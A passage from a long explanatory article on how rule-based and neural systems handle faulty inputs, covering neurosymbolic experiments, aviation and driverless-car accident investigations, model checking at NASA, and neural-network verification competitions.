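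The original network also output no explanation for its conclusions. Makni and colleagues added a second network to predict the derivation a rule-based reasoner would have recorded. Its predictions matched the reasoner's derivations in 95.9 per cent of cases on an artificial university dataset and 97.9 per cent on conference data. A network given only the conclusion, without the facts behind it, reached about 73 per cent on the university data. One wrong derivation cited a professor's undergraduate degree instead of a doctorate.

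Unlike a justification in a truth maintenance system, this derivation is predicted separately from the answer, so withdrawing the fact it mentions may not change the first network's answer. Makni and colleagues had not yet tested the explanations on noisy data, where users would need them most.

Riegel, Gray and colleagues tested contradictory knowledge in *Logical Neural Networks* (2020) by adding axioms that made an ontology inconsistent. Each unit in their network represents part of a logical formula and has a lower and an upper bound on its truth. If the evidence puts the lower bound above the upper one, the network detects a contradiction, and training can then reduce the influence of the rules responsible. They argue that this makes the network resilient to inconsistent knowledge. But people wrote the formulas that determine the network's structure, so the test supports building logic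 into a network and provides little evidence about networks without it.

### Reworded problems and poisoned training

Researchers can compare the two kinds of system by giving both the same written logic problems. In LINC, which Olausson, Gu and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model translates the premises into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for objects, properties and words such as "all". A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then checks whether the conclusion follows. In the purely neural methods, the language model reasons in ordinary text.

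When researchers altered the wording of such problems, LINC's results changed less than the neural methods' results, but LINC got fewer answers right overall. Most of its errors came from translating the problems into formal logic.

The sensor premises from the previous section show how translation can go wrong. One sentence might be "the heater on sensor three is working", and the rule might begin "if sensor three's heating element has not failed". A translator could turn these into two unrelated properties, Working and Failed. The prover then can't connect them and reports that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the translation lacks a premise that was implicit in the original text. This mistake makes the system abstain. If the translator instead reverses an "only if", the prover may give a valid proof of a false conclusion, and nothing in the proof would reveal the mistake.

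Bad data can also enter during training. In data poisoning, an attacker changes training examples so that a system learns something false. Rejecting examples that violate a rule might protect the system, but research published in 2026 found that this protection depends on the logic of the task.

Suppose three airspeed sensors can each be healthy or faulty, which gives eight combinations. The rule "exactly one sensor is faulty" rejects five of them, so it would catch many false labels, whereas "at least one sensor is healthy" rejects only one and would catch very few. Even the stricter rule can't detect a label that marks the wrong sensor as the only faulty one.

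### How far the tests are from systems in service

Across these tests, explicit rules helped most when the data fit their assumptions, and networks did best on data like their training data. Systems that combined the two had weaknesses of both. In the 2025 engine competition, a rule made the network's false alarms permanent, and in LINC, a sound prover worked from faulty translations.

Very little of this evidence concerns safety-critical equipment in use. The engine was real and its signals are standard in production cars, but it ran on a test bench and researchers introduced the faults. NASA's power system was in a laboratory, and the mission it could abort was imaginary. The knowledge graphs described universities and conferences.

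The 2025 competition included a rocket engine, but only in simulation, because creating real faults in an engine could destroy it. Pill and colleagues gave entrants one simulator and evaluated their programs on a second, which had slightly different physical parameters and some undisclosed faults. This tests whether a program can cope with an imperfect model and report a fault as unknown. Both abilities matter in real use. The test can't show whether the second simulator fails in the same ways as a real engine.

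An operator could run a symbolic reasoner and a network side by side on live data, with neither in control. This would remove the doubts about simulated faults, but a real fault could take a very long time to occur. None occurred in the components Livingstone 2 was monitoring during its long runs on its satellite.

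## Failures in service

The failures in this section come from investigations of aircraft and car accidents. The aircraft computers followed fixed rules written by engineers. None of them was a truth maintenance system, so the accidents show how fixed rules can fail but give no evidence about belief revision. The cars combined learned perception with hand-written logic, and both contributed to the accidents.

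### One bad sensor among several

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it twice pitched nose-down without any command from the crew. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. One of the three units that supply air data had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, marked as valid. The dangerous spikes were in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the flight-control computers push the nose down when they detect a high value.

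Using simulations by Airbus that matched the recorded elevator movements, the ATSB reconstructed the first pitch-down:

1. Sensor one's value jumped to about 50° while the true angle was about 2°. The computers detected the disagreement, set the current readings aside and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended within a second. A separate rule would have rejected the unit for the rest of the flight, but only after more than a second of disagreement.
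3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, the computers took the average of sensors one and two. For this one sample they did not compare the sensors with each other or limit how fast the value could change. A second spike was present at that moment, so the average was (50.6 + 2.3)/2, or about 26°.
4. Two protective functions responded to the apparent stall, one with 4° of elevator movement and the other with 6°. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

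A longer fault would have been less dangerous, because the computers would have rejected the unit. They could also handle a single spike, a lasting jump or a steady drift.

A median of the three sensors would have given about 2°. The designers used the median for most other measurements but avoided it here because sensors two and three sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both can be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong even if sensor one were correct. To guard against this, the designers used an average, which allowed a single faulty sensor to affect the result.

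Redundant computers didn't help either. Each computer has a second channel that repeats the first channel's calculations. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but they worked from the same specification. The channels disagreed during the pitch-down only because they sampled the spike at slightly different times. A second computer then took control of the elevators, but it ran the same algorithm and commanded another pitch-down less than three minutes after the first.

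Comparing the value with the median once more at the end of step 3 would have caught the error. Keeping a record of the unit's recent output would also have caught it, because the unit had been sending spikes for two minutes and the computers had treated each one as a new event. Airbus first gave crews a new procedure. When a similar fault occurred on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm so that, according to the ATSB, incorrect data from any one unit cannot affect it.

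In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which killed 346 people, a simple rule acted on false sensor readings. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a function called MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor showed a high angle while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21° too high, and Indonesian investigators traced the error to a faulty calibration at a repair shop. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor jumped to about 75° while the right one showed about 15°.

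In both cases the contradicting value was available from the other sensor, and MCAS did not use it. MCAS could have been switched off whenever the sensors disagreed, without identifying the faulty one. This would have done little harm, because MCAS existed for rare manoeuvres at high angles of attack. Boeing's revised software switches it off if the sensors differ by 5.5° or more. The original software also pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots corrected the tail, and did not treat their correction as evidence against the sensor. The revised version acts only once for each high reading.

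A problem that may resemble the Qantas one appeared in 2025. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the A320's flight controls. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that the European regulator's order affected about 6,000 aircraft. The order followed a flight on which an A320 briefly pitched down without a command. Based on a preliminary assessment, the regulator called a malfunction in one flight-control computer a "possible contributing factor" (AVweb, *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft*), so the cause is not established. If radiation was responsible, the data were corrupted inside the computer, where comparing the sensors might not reveal the error. The ATSB also considered a particle strike as the trigger for the Qantas spikes but found too little evidence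 to decide.

### A conflict detected and handed to the crew

On 1 June 2009, the computers on Air France flight 447 detected conflicting airspeed readings while the A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot tubes, which are used to measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls reverted to a mode without stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the readings first became inconsistent, killing all 228 people on board.

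The original fault, a wrong speed reading, lasted 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right-hand one, according to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. But within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, the pilots' inputs had taken the aircraft outside the range in which it could fly normally.

The computers abstained correctly by the standards of the opening section, since they no longer had a reliable speed. However, the cockpit's message screen listed the functions that had failed without clearly stating the reason, which was that the airspeeds disagreed. The pilots noticed that they had lost the speed indications, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, with its tables of pitch and thrust. They had never practised it at high altitude. The BEA reviewed 17 similar events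 and found that those crews had also rarely used the procedure, and that some had struggled to choose a procedure amid so many warnings.

Two other rules made the handover harder. The first controlled the flight director, a pair of crossbars on each pilot's display that show which way to steer. The bars vanish when fewer than two sources of air data are valid, and reappear automatically about a second after two sources agree again, even if both are wrong. On this flight the bars disappeared and returned several times, and the BEA thinks they may have contradicted what the pilots needed to do to avoid a stall.

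The second rule silenced the stall warning whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. It was meant to prevent false warnings, because the angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work. But a deep stall also disturbs the measured speeds. The warning sounded when the pilot lowered the nose and the readings became valid again, then stopped when he raised it and they became invalid. At least twice, he responded to the warning by raising the nose, which worsened the stall and stopped the warning.

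When the warning system had no valid angle-of-attack data, it defaulted to "no stall". A safer rule would have kept the warning on until valid data showed that the stall had ended. The BEA suggests that a permanently active stall warning might be beneficial.

A check against other data could also have exposed the bad speeds, even if all three probes had iced up equally. The BEA gives the example of an A330 cruising at a true airspeed of 461 knots into a 30-knot headwind, which gives a ground speed of 431 knots. If ice reduces the calculated airspeed to 182 knots, the aircraft's computers calculate a tailwind of 249 knots. The wind can't change by almost 280 knots within seconds, so a rule limiting how fast it can change would have identified the airspeed as the likely error. The rule couldn't have supplied an exact airspeed, but it could have triggered a message identifying the problem.

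### Losing track of a pedestrian

In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking's report on the board's findings, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

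The Uber car's software alternated between labelling the pedestrian a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software treated a vehicle or bicycle as travelling in the same direction as the car, in the next lane, and an unknown object as stationary. Each time the label changed, it treated her as a new object and lost the history of her movement.

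If the software detects a person 6 metres to the left of the car's path and, a second later, 4.6 metres to the left, it can calculate that she is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in a little over three seconds. With only the second position, it has to assume a speed, and none of the assumptions in Uber's software had her crossing the road.

The learned part of the system produced the unstable labels. The designers seem to have chosen the system's assumptions and decided to discard the history when the label changed. Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes the board's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A better classifier might have prevented the crash, but so might a tracker that kept every position regardless of the label, because the pedestrian's earlier positions did not depend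 on how she was classified. A truth maintenance system with correct records would have withdrawn "she is a bicycle" and kept those positions.

Two possible backups also failed. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking because its radar might have interfered with the test sensors. The human operator was supposed to watch the road, and the safety board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

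### The wrong kind of stop

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired, found that the taxi correctly detected, classified and tracked her before it hit her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The taxi then misclassified the impact as a collision with its side.

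The Cruise robotaxi classified a frontal impact as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have stopped where it was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the pedestrian had dropped out of the lidar's view, and that the car dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. The car had also misjudged its own position. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it had little reason to pull over.

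Either a trained model or a set of written rules could have misclassified the impact. The choice between stopping and pulling over looks like written policy, which was reasonable for most collisions because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. But the policy had no condition for a person who had been directly in front of the car and then disappeared. Her last tracked position suggested she might be underneath. A rule against moving until the system could account for her would have kept the car still despite the misclassification.

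The evidence for this case is weaker than for the aircraft accidents. Koopman (2024) draws on Exponent's findings in a safety analysis of the accident, but notes that Cruise commissioned the investigation and that the technical part is redacted.

### Too many requests for help

A driverless car can also refer uncertain cases to a person. This worked badly in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from staff that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the outage caused a spike in these requests and the resulting backlog delayed some cars and added to the congestion.

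A queue like this can grow quickly. As an invented example, suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. Requesting help is sensible for one car, but here a single cause led many cars to request it at once.

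This account comes from Waymo, but it is plausible because it describes a weakness in the company's own system. The rule for dark signals was sound, but the fallback did not have enough capacity. A system that detected a regional outage could have reduced the number of requests. Smart Cities Dive, a news site, reported in January 2026 that Waymo was updating its cars to give them more context about such outages. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the scale of the disruption was concerning.

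### Four failure modes

The cases fall into four groups, and two of them belong in more than one.

| Failure mode | Cases | Evidence the system already had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong value passed as valid | Qantas 72; both 737 MAX accidents | Readings from the other angle-of-attack sensors |
| Missing data treated as the absence of danger | Air France 447's stall warning; Cruise | A stall warning seconds earlier; the pedestrian's last position |
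| Good data discarded | Uber | The pedestrian's earlier positions |
| A fallback that failed or caused harm | Air France 447's handover; Cruise's pull-over; Waymo's requests | The detected airspeed conflict; the pedestrian's last position; many similar requests at once |

In every case the system already had information that could have changed the outcome, so better sensors were not the only remedy or the most obvious one. But the relevant information is easier to pick out after an accident. Each extra check can also raise false alarms, which the stall-warning rule on Air France 447 was meant to prevent.

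The records don't show that a neural network would have done better in the aircraft. Nobody had encountered the Qantas unit's pattern of spikes before 2006, so a network trained on earlier flights would have had no examples of it. It might have smoothed the spikes out or responded to them unexpectedly.

### Bad inputs that nobody counted

Accident records include only events that caused harm or disruption, and nobody has a count of the bad inputs that these systems handled well. Suppose one system causes an accident after 1,000 bad inputs and another after a million. Each has one accident on its record, although the second system's accident rate per bad input is a thousand times lower.

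The failure rate in the Qantas case depends heavily on whether failures are counted per flight with faulty data or per flight hour. The ATSB knew of three flights on which an air-data unit had produced this pattern of spikes, and the aircraft pitched down on one of them, a failure rate of one in three. The accident was also the only one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, which makes the algorithm look extremely reliable. Neither figure measures how often the computers received false angle-of-attack data and handled it correctly. Crews would not have noticed many of these successes, because the computers could reject a faulty unit without displaying a warning.

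Reports of near-accidents provide only some of the missing evidence. The crews in the BEA's 17 similar events kept or regained control, which shows that the handover could work, but the BEA also found that crews often report incidents too imprecisely for investigators to learn much from them. An engineer therefore can't calculate the failure rate of a handover by dividing one accident by 18 events.

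Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the power cut. Companies rarely publish such counts of successes, but to calculate a success rate, an engineer would also need the number of crossings at which a car waited too long or blocked the road.

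## What can be proved about each kind of system

A proof can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs that have never occurred. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried, and engineers cannot estimate a failure rate for bad inputs from accident records. They can prove properties of both rules and networks, but only properties they can define precisely.

### Gaps and clashes in a set of rules

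Suppose each of three airspeed sensors reports "high" (above 200 knots), "low" or nothing, which counts as "unknown". A designer writes three rules:

1. If at least two sensors report high, the answer is high.
2. If at least two sensors report low, the answer is low.
3. If all three are unknown, decline to answer.

A short program can check all 3³ = 27 possible patterns of reports, and it shows that 12 have no rule for what the controller should do. Six of these contain one high, one low and one unknown, and in the other six only one sensor reports. Two faults are enough to produce any of the 12.

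The program also finds that rules 1 and 2 never clash, because three sensors cannot supply two highs and two lows. If the designer adds a fourth sensor and keeps the rules, they clash in 6 of the 81 patterns.

An engineer can check that two rules never conflict without listing all of the roughly 3.5 billion patterns that twenty sensors can produce. The engineer writes "some pattern triggers both rules" as a logical formula and gives it to a solver. If the solver shows that the formula has no solution, the rules are consistent for every pattern. The solver can take exponential time in the worst case, but solvers handle many very large formulas in practice.

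### The Remote Agent deadlock

Rules without gaps or contradictions are no use if the program running them stops. In a deadlock, parts of a program wait for events that can no longer happen. For example, a task checks for a new airspeed reading, finds none, and goes to sleep until a message wakes it. If the reading arrives between the check and the sleep, the wake-up message comes too early and the task may sleep forever. The programmer can prevent this by putting the check and the sleep in a critical section, which other tasks cannot interrupt.

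Testing often misses such errors because they depend on exact timing. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and perhaps only a few of those cause a deadlock. A model checker explores every possible order in a simplified model of the program.

NASA used the model checker SPIN on Remote Agent, the software that later ran Livingstone on Deep Space One. It checked the executive, the part that issues commands to the spacecraft. According to slides by Pecheur, building the model took a month and a half and checking it took less than a week. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that SPIN found five errors in how tasks interact, and that the developers acknowledged testing would not have found them. One of the five exposed a major design flaw, according to *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*.

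Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft at 11 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. At 7 the next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine as expected. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which carries a statement from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that the component issuing commands had stopped while some of the other software kept running. The spacecraft was safe, so the team gathered diagnostic data before halting the experiment at 4:10 p.m. The experiment had met about 70 per cent of its objectives by then, and a second run on 21 May completed the rest.

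NASA researchers then spent a weekend testing whether formal methods could have found the fault. One group picked out suspect sections of code, and another modelled them in Java and checked them with SPIN and a newer tool, Java PathFinder. The fault was the same as one of five faults SPIN had found two years earlier. *Model Checking Programs* explains that it was a missing critical section, and that programmers had later introduced the same mistake in a sibling module.

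Remote Agent had also been through a demanding test programme. Bernard and colleagues accepted new features only after the whole system had run its reference scenarios on every available testbed. These tests still missed the deadlock, which is good evidence that model checking finds errors that testing misses. However, the check covered only the code that the team had modelled. Checking the sibling module would have required modelling it too, which was the slow part of the process.

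### Livingstone PathFinder

A diagnosis program can run without deadlock and still identify the wrong part as faulty. Proving that this never happens is difficult because the diagnosis depends on a long history of commands and readings. Lindsey and Pecheur, in *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications*, describe a compromise called Livingstone PathFinder, which runs the real diagnosis engine through families of simulated scenarios.

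An engineer writes a scenario file that lists the possible commands and faults and the orders in which they can occur. If the file has three commands in a fixed order and one of two faults at any point, there are eight possible sequences, and the tool runs all eight. After each step it compares Livingstone's diagnoses with the fault it injected. It then restores an earlier state and tries the next branch.

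Lindsey and Pecheur applied it to a 535-component Livingstone model of part of the propulsion system on the X-34, an experimental NASA space vehicle. Thirty scenarios based on the development team's own tests revealed no errors under the most useful check, but a broader mix of commands and faults, with over 10,000 states, revealed five. At 50 to 100 states a minute, the larger run would take roughly two to three hours.

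In one of the five, the simulator commanded a helium valve to close, but the valve stuck open. Livingstone detected a problem but wrongly attributed it to a position sensor. Its first four diagnoses were versions of this mistake, and the fifth was an unknown fault in the valve. Lindsey and Pecheur had not yet found the cause of the misdiagnosis, which could have been the fault probabilities, a search that stopped too early, or an error in Livingstone itself.

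The check that found these errors raises an alarm only if every diagnosis includes a fault that has not occurred, so the diagnosis "nothing is wrong" always passes. A stricter check, which required one diagnosis to match the injected faults exactly, could detect missed faults, but it produced too many irrelevant reports because a broken part often has no visible effect until the spacecraft uses it. The tool was therefore better at finding falsely reported faults than missed ones.

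The simulator also used the same model as the diagnosis engine. This lets an engineer test the engine assuming the model is perfect, but Lindsey and Pecheur say inaccurate models are a main source of problems in such systems. They planned to add independent simulators.

### Deadlines, and premises that may be false

An engineer can prove that a program answers in time only by bounding its longest possible calculation. This is easy for a vote on three sensors, which needs only a few comparisons. A diagnosis program usually has to cut its search short, as Livingstone 2 did. An ordinary feed-forward network is easier to bound because it performs the same sequence of calculations for every input.

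None of these proofs shows that the rules describe the world correctly. Platzer notes in *Intersymbolic AI* (2024) that logical inference draws correct conclusions only from correct premises, and that formalising all the relevant facts about the world is nearly infeasible. A program proved to return the median of three readings will return a wrong speed if all three probes give the same wrong reading.

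Software can also be proved to meet a specification that is itself wrong. The Qantas A330's software followed a flawed specification, so a proof that it met the specification would probably have succeeded. To find the error, an engineer would have had to try to prove a property of the aircraft, such as that one faulty sensor can never cause a pitch-down.

Proofs of this kind are possible for real aviation systems if the relevant physics is simple enough. Platzer cites work that used logic to prove safety properties of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and to find bugs in it.

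### One silent sensor and two functions

The property that researchers most often try to prove about networks is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input don't change the answer. For a classifier f, an input x and a permitted change ε, it requires:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in each input i, class f(x′) = class f(x)

For a network that outputs a number, the last part becomes |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is the largest acceptable change in the output.

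A missing reading is a larger change to a single input. Suppose sensors one and two read 250 knots and sensor three is silent. To cover every value that a program might put in the empty slot, let the third input s be anything from 0 to 400. A reasonable requirement is then:

for every s from 0 to 400, |f(250, 250, s) − 250| ≤ 10

Interval bounds are the simplest way to check this. The verifier replaces each input with its lowest and highest possible values and calculates the resulting range at each step. For the average, the lowest output is (250 + 250 + 0)/3 ≈ 167 and the highest is (250 + 250 + 400)/3 = 300. The average therefore fails the requirement, and s = 0 is a counterexample. The median passes because two of the three values are always 250.

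This difference does not depend on whether the function is a neural network. Most of the networks here use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Three such units are enough to calculate the median of a, b and c:

1. h₁ = ReLU(a − b). The smaller of a and b is p = a − h₁, and the larger is q = b + h₁.
2. h₂ = ReLU(q − c). The smaller of q and c is r = q − h₂.
3. h₃ = ReLU(p − r). The median is r + h₃.

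The guarantee is the same as for a median written as a rule, whether an engineer sets these weights by hand or training arrives at an equivalent network. A plain average has no such guarantee, even when written as a rule.

Proving it takes more care for the network, because simple interval bounds are too wide. With a and b at 250, h₂, r and h₃ each lie between 0 and 250. Adding the ranges of r and h₃ gives an output between 0 and 500, although the true output is always 250. This happens because the method treats h₂ and h₃ as unrelated, when in this case they are always equal.

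Complete search splits the problem into cases in which each ReLU is assumed to be either on or off. In each case the network reduces to a linear formula, which the verifier can check exactly. If s is at least 250, h₂ and h₃ are zero and the output is 250. If s is below 250, r equals s and h₃ equals 250 − s, so the output is s + (250 − s) = 250. But n units can have 2ⁿ on/off combinations, which is about 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 units. Modern verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits a case only when its bounds are too wide.

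Better bounds reduce the number of splits. In a relaxation, the verifier replaces each uncertain ReLU with a band between straight lines. The input z to h₂ ranges from −150 to 250, so the verifier can use the facts that h₂ is at least 0, at least z, and at most 0.625 × (z + 150). The band is loose at z = 0, where it allows any value up to about 94 although the real output is 0. But it lets the verifier carry linear formulas through the network instead of separate ranges. In the median network, h₂ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and leaves exactly 250 without splitting.

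Interval bounds and relaxations can overestimate the range of outputs but never underestimate it. If the estimated range meets the requirement, the verifier has a proof. If it doesn't, the network may still be safe, and the verifier has to search further or report "unknown".

The guarantee for the median also depends on how many sensors can fail. If two sensors are silent and can take any value from 0 to 400, the median can be anything from 0 to 400. The average then has a narrower range, from 83 to 350, but neither range is useful. A verifier can prove what happens after one or two failures, but it cannot determine how many probes ice will block.

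### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. A tool solves a problem by either proving the property or finding a counterexample before time runs out. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

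The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
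| Indoor objects, slight camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN's score of 94 per cent is the share of problems it solved. Over a third of those ended in a counterexample, so the score is not the share of networks that are safe. Nearly a third of all the problems concerned very small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Without them, its score is 91 per cent.

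ACAS Xu shows how much verification tools have improved. Its 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units, advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid another. One of the ten properties to be checked is roughly that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that the way is clear. Early attempts took from seconds to days per problem, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Another set of 50 problems based on these networks is named for monotonicity, which generally means that raising an input never moves the output in the wrong direction. On that set, four tools found a counterexample every time.

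The aircraft-parts networks, which estimate a component's remaining life from a series of measurements, come closest to the problem of faulty sensors. Some of the properties require the estimate to stay stable when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5 to 40 per cent. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in this set, so an engineer can now realistically check networks of this size for some kinds of sensor error in advance.

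The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has 138 million, but some of its problems involved changes to only one pixel of an image. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner solved only 62 per cent of their problems. That problem set excluded any that a simple method could prove, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

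Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer properties. Under the rules, such a claim counts as correct unless somebody finds a counterexample, and the designers had already removed images for which an attack could find one. ACT's claims may be right, but it was penalized for ten answers in other sets that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Verifiers are software and have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one such penalty, and α,β-CROWN received one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, received none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. Most verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the network runs with rounded numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change on real hardware. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. Safety engineers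 will probably need such proofs before they can rely on a verifier's answer.

### Why perception resists specification

An engineer can write properties for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. The inputs to a camera network are pixels, and nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian, which is why the car uses a network.

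Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from an image with a known label and requiring the network's answer to stay the same for all images close to it. This covers only a small region around each chosen image. It also doesn't establish that the network will be right about a new image, since a network that always answers "pedestrian" is perfectly robust.

The permitted changes are also usually tiny. In the camera-movement problems above, the movements include 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. Narayanan and colleagues simulated a camera shift 10,000 times as far and 4,000 times the angle. When a camera goes dark, almost every pixel changes by a large amount, and the correct answer may be to abstain.

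Robustness to larger input changes is harder to prove, partly because networks are less often robust to them. Ladner and colleagues list two image classifiers of the same design, each trained to be provably robust. For the first, each pixel can change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. This classifier labels 84 per cent of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66 per cent. For the second, each pixel can change by up to 8 steps. It labels 57 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35 per cent.

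Another approach is to connect the network to a second network that generates images from a few meaningful numbers. In one set of problems, four numbers describe an aircraft's position on a taxiway, its heading and the surroundings. The generator turns them into a camera image, and a controller network steers from the image. Nine tools solved all 60 of these problems, proving 59 of the properties. A verifier can thus cover a whole range of positions, but only for images that the generator can produce, which may not include fog, for example.

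### Proofs about combined systems

An engineer can sometimes prove properties of a combined system by splitting the proof into parts. Platzer describes research that combines network verification with theorem proving for controllers. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle and can slow by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A theorem prover can show that the car stays safe if it always starts braking at 40 metres or more. A network verifier can then check that the learned controller brakes at every such distance and speed. Together, the results show that the car stops in time if its brakes and distance sensor work. If the sensor reads 60 metres when the gap is 30, the car hits the obstacle even though both proofs remain valid.

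In another design, a neural network turns an image into symbols and a logic program applies rules to them. In differentiable reasoning, error signals also pass back through the rules to the network during training, so the network learns which symbols lead to correct answers. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) compared systems of this kind with purely neural ones. They used the Scallop library, which saves time by keeping only the most probable combinations of symbols.

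They attacked both kinds of system with adversarial perturbations. In the table, "lost" is the share of a system's accuracy that the attack removed. The ranges cover versions of Scallop that keep different numbers of combinations.

| Task | Network alone: accuracy | Lost | With rules: accuracy | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add five handwritten digits | 28% | 99% | 96–97% | 10–11% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 31% | 98–98.5% | 7–9% |
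| Classify everyday images | 77% | 97% | 71–72% | 94–97% |
| Identify leaves | 86% | 60% | 81–85% | 68–79% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86% | 66% | 85–88% | 81–87% |
| Decide whether a path joins two dots | 73% | 71% | 73% | 97–99% |

The rules helped greatly with arithmetic and counting, where they are exactly right and the network would otherwise have to learn them. In the leaf, speech and path tasks, adding rules made the system easier to attack. Under ordinary damage such as fog and blur, the network lost 28 per cent of its accuracy in the counting task, while the combined system lost about 14 per cent. On everyday images, the two lost similar shares.

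The path task shows that correct rules can be applied to symbols that don't describe the image. The network was supposed to mark the dots and the pieces of path, and the rules would then work out whether the pieces connected the dots. Instead, the network drew almost the same circuit for every image and switched one dot on or off to indicate its answer. Its accuracy looked normal, and one could still have proved that the rules handled connections correctly. Richards and colleagues could detect the problem because the symbols were visible, which is an advantage over a network alone.

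None of these figures is a proof, because a stronger attack might find errors that these attacks missed. Scallop was the only neurosymbolic system in the study, so others could behave differently.

### Rules that a program learns

Some researchers argue that learning would be safer if it produced rules. In inductive logic programming, a program receives facts, background rules and labelled examples, and searches for further rules that explain the examples. From records of past faults it might learn "a sensor is faulty if it differs from both others by more than 30 knots". An engineer can read this rule, notice that it can mark a correct sensor as faulty when the other two are wrong, and add a condition. For suitable rule languages, a solver can also check whether the learned rules imply a safety requirement, by testing whether they contradict its negation.

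These advantages over searching a network's weights apply to a narrow range of problems. The examples must already consist of symbols, so the method can't start from raw camera images, and it performs worse than neural networks on most tasks. Verification can also be difficult. In the worst case, checking a logic program can be as hard as checking a network, and for some richer kinds of requirement the time needed can grow far faster than exponentially.

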